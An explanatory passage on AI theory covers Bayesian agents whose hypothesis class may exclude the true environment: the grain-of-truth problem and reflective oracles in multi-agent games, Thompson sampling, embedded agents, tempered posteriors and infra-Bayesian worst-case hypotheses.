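A dogmatic prior is far from the standard one, so the bounds are almost uninformative for it. They are completely uninformative for an agent whose class never contains the true environment, because ε is then 1, even if the class contains a very similar one, such as a coin with a 0.501 probability of heads in place of a fair coin. But if the true environment is outside M only once in a thousand draws and the agent's weights are otherwise right, ε is 0.001 and the average loss remains small.

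### Environments that contain other agents

A class can exclude the true environment because its designer overlooked something. When the environment contains other learning agents, even a very careful designer will find it hard to avoid excluding it.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayes-optimal players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own policy. Their theorem requires each player's prior to give positive weight to the policies that the others actually follow, a condition known as a *grain of truth*.

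*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3/4 each, two who defect get 1/4 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player is likely enough to defect soon, and then defect. This response is one of the policies each player considers possible, so both players have a grain of truth.

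If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, the Bayes-optimal response to this larger set is no longer in it. Two Bayes-optimal players who both use the larger set therefore each face an opponent they consider impossible.

Enlarging the class doesn't generally help, because the best response to a richer class is usually more complex than anything in the class. If M consists of all computable environments, no program computes the Bayes-optimal policy. An environment that contains a second such agent is then typically not computable either, so it lies outside M. Before 2016, researchers knew only small classes with a grain of truth, and several theorems showed that certain desirable properties of such classes are incompatible.

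### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agents. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may use random bits and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

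This freedom prevents paradoxes. If a program asks the oracle which of the program's two possible outputs is more likely and then produces the other one, any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program produces each output with probability 1/2, and both answers are permissible.

For agents with two actions, the construction works as follows:

1. The class M contains every environment that a program with random bits and access to the oracle can compute. If a program might stop producing output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible percepts.
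2. A program with the oracle can also compute the mixture ξ over this class, so ξ belongs to M.
3. To choose between two actions, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the actions' values. It asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. In a tie, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal.
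4. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore computable with the oracle, and M contains environments that include other Bayes-optimal agents.

Step 3 avoids the obstacle that exact ties posed for ordinary programs.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm guesses approximate answers to the first k questions, runs the programs for k steps to look for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds one. The guesses eventually settle, though nobody can tell when. This also means a reflective oracle is weaker than a device that solves the halting problem.

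### What a grain of truth guarantees

With this class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayes-optimal agents that know which game they are playing and know that the others are Bayesian too. If they also have to learn the game, the theorem no longer applies, and a grain of truth is not enough.

The counterexample uses matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The first player then wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but if each has a dogmatic prior for its own pattern, neither ever changes its policy. Both priors give the true environment positive weight, and both agents correctly predict the results of their own policies. Even so, their play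 never approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class that contains μ. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that if all agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response goes to 1. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, and the agents don't need to know the game in advance.

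Even with this guarantee, the agents may respond badly in situations that their play never reaches, because they don't learn about those situations. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, so in the prisoner's dilemma they may end up defecting forever. Like asymptotic optimality, the criterion doesn't account for lasting damage from exploration.

### Agents as part of their environment

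Two proposals from 2025 drop the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. It can then use its own choices as evidence about other agents that work in a similar way.

This changes what the agent considers optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability q. Cooperation then has an expected reward of 3q/4, and defection has 1 − 3q/4, so the agent cooperates if q is above 2/3. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, so it recommends defection even against an exact copy.

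The proposal uses reflective oracles to ensure a grain of truth. Its agents provably converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. This standard is weaker than requiring a best response to what the others would actually do, and agents that reject evidential reasoning would not accept it as rational.

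The second proposal assumes that the agent's class can never include the true environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a finite machine that runs inside a much larger computation. For example, the agent could be a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. To the agent, the rest of the computation is a POMDP with infinitely many states. Increasing the agent's capacity doesn't remove the problem, because the environment that contains the agent always has more capacity.

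Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose an objective, *interactivity*, that doesn't require the agent to converge on a fixed solution. Interactivity is high if the agent's future behavior is complex but still predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning does poorly. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks reached higher levels as their capacity grew. But interactivity is not reward, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would do well on an external task.

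### Larger classes and slower updates

The most direct remedy for a misspecified class is to add environments until it contains μ. The seller would learn the true line if the range for a extended to 42 and the range for b to 4. Adding an environment does little harm to prediction. Giving it a weight of 1/1000 raises the limit on prediction error for any environment already in the class by less than 0.002 bits.

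Adding environments to the class can harm an agent that acts. A single new environment can destroy the self-optimizing property, and worst-case bounds on the number of errors can grow in proportion to the number of environments. If Lewandowski and colleagues are right about embedded agents, no class that such an agent can represent is large enough to contain the true environment.

The statistician Peter Grünwald has proposed changing the update rule. A *tempered posterior* raises the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

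w_η(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 1/2 the agent needs about twice as much data to become equally certain. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 why a smaller η can help. In their regression problems, the noise varied between data points, but every model in the class assumed constant noise. The ordinary posterior spread its weight over needlessly complex models and predicted poorly, even though the class contained a simple model with the right average predictions.

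Berk's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a class of limited complexity. In a richer class, a mixture of bad models can assign the data a higher probability than the best single model, so the posterior need not concentrate on that model. With a small enough η, the tempered posterior concentrates near the best model. Grünwald's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data.

These guarantees cover data that the agent doesn't influence. A fixed η doesn't change which members are closest to μ, so the Berk-Nash equilibria stay the same. The seller still makes the same mistake, and the agent with three lights still abandons the lever. In the fair-coin example, tempering only delays the swings. With η = 0.1, typical odds after 100 tosses are 3 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, but they reach 59,049 to 1 after 10,000 tosses.

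An agent can plan with tempered predictions, but a policy's value is then no longer the posterior-weighted average of its values in the environments in M. Hutter's inequality and the proof of Pareto optimality both depend on that identity, so the agent loses these guarantees even when μ is in M.

### Sets of environments and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, changes what a hypothesis is. A hypothesis no longer has to give a probability for every percept. It can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open, which makes it a set S of environments. The agent maximizes

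Σᵢ w(i) · min_{ν∈Sᵢ} V(π, ν),

the weighted average of the worst-case values over its hypotheses. When it updates, it also keeps track of the value at stake in histories that did not occur, so that its original plan remains optimal.

In the example with the lights, one hypothesis could be that the lever gives a reward with probability at least 0.7, whatever the lights do. This hypothesis is a set of environments that contains μ, although neither ν_A nor ν_B equals μ. An agent with only this hypothesis doesn't need an accurate model of the lights. It pulls the lever because the worst case of 0.7 is better than the safe 0.5, and it receives 0.8 on average.

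Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also considers the worst case, but each of its candidates is a complete environment, and its guarantees require μ to be one of them. The infra-Bayesian agent's guarantees only require one of its sets of environments to contain μ.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy used this approach to prove guarantees for repeated decisions. Each model assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every decision. In each round, an opponent who knows the history can choose any distribution from the set that the true model assigns to the agent's decision. Regret compares the agent's reward with the best worst-case reward under the true model. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow no faster than the number of rounds raised to some fixed power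 below one. The results don't address how much computation the agent needs.

This guarantee is weaker than optimality in μ. An agent that guards only against the worst case may pass up an available reward. If the hypothesis in the example allowed the lever any success rate from 0 to 1, it would certainly contain the true rate, but the worst-case rate would be 0 and the agent would always choose the safe option.
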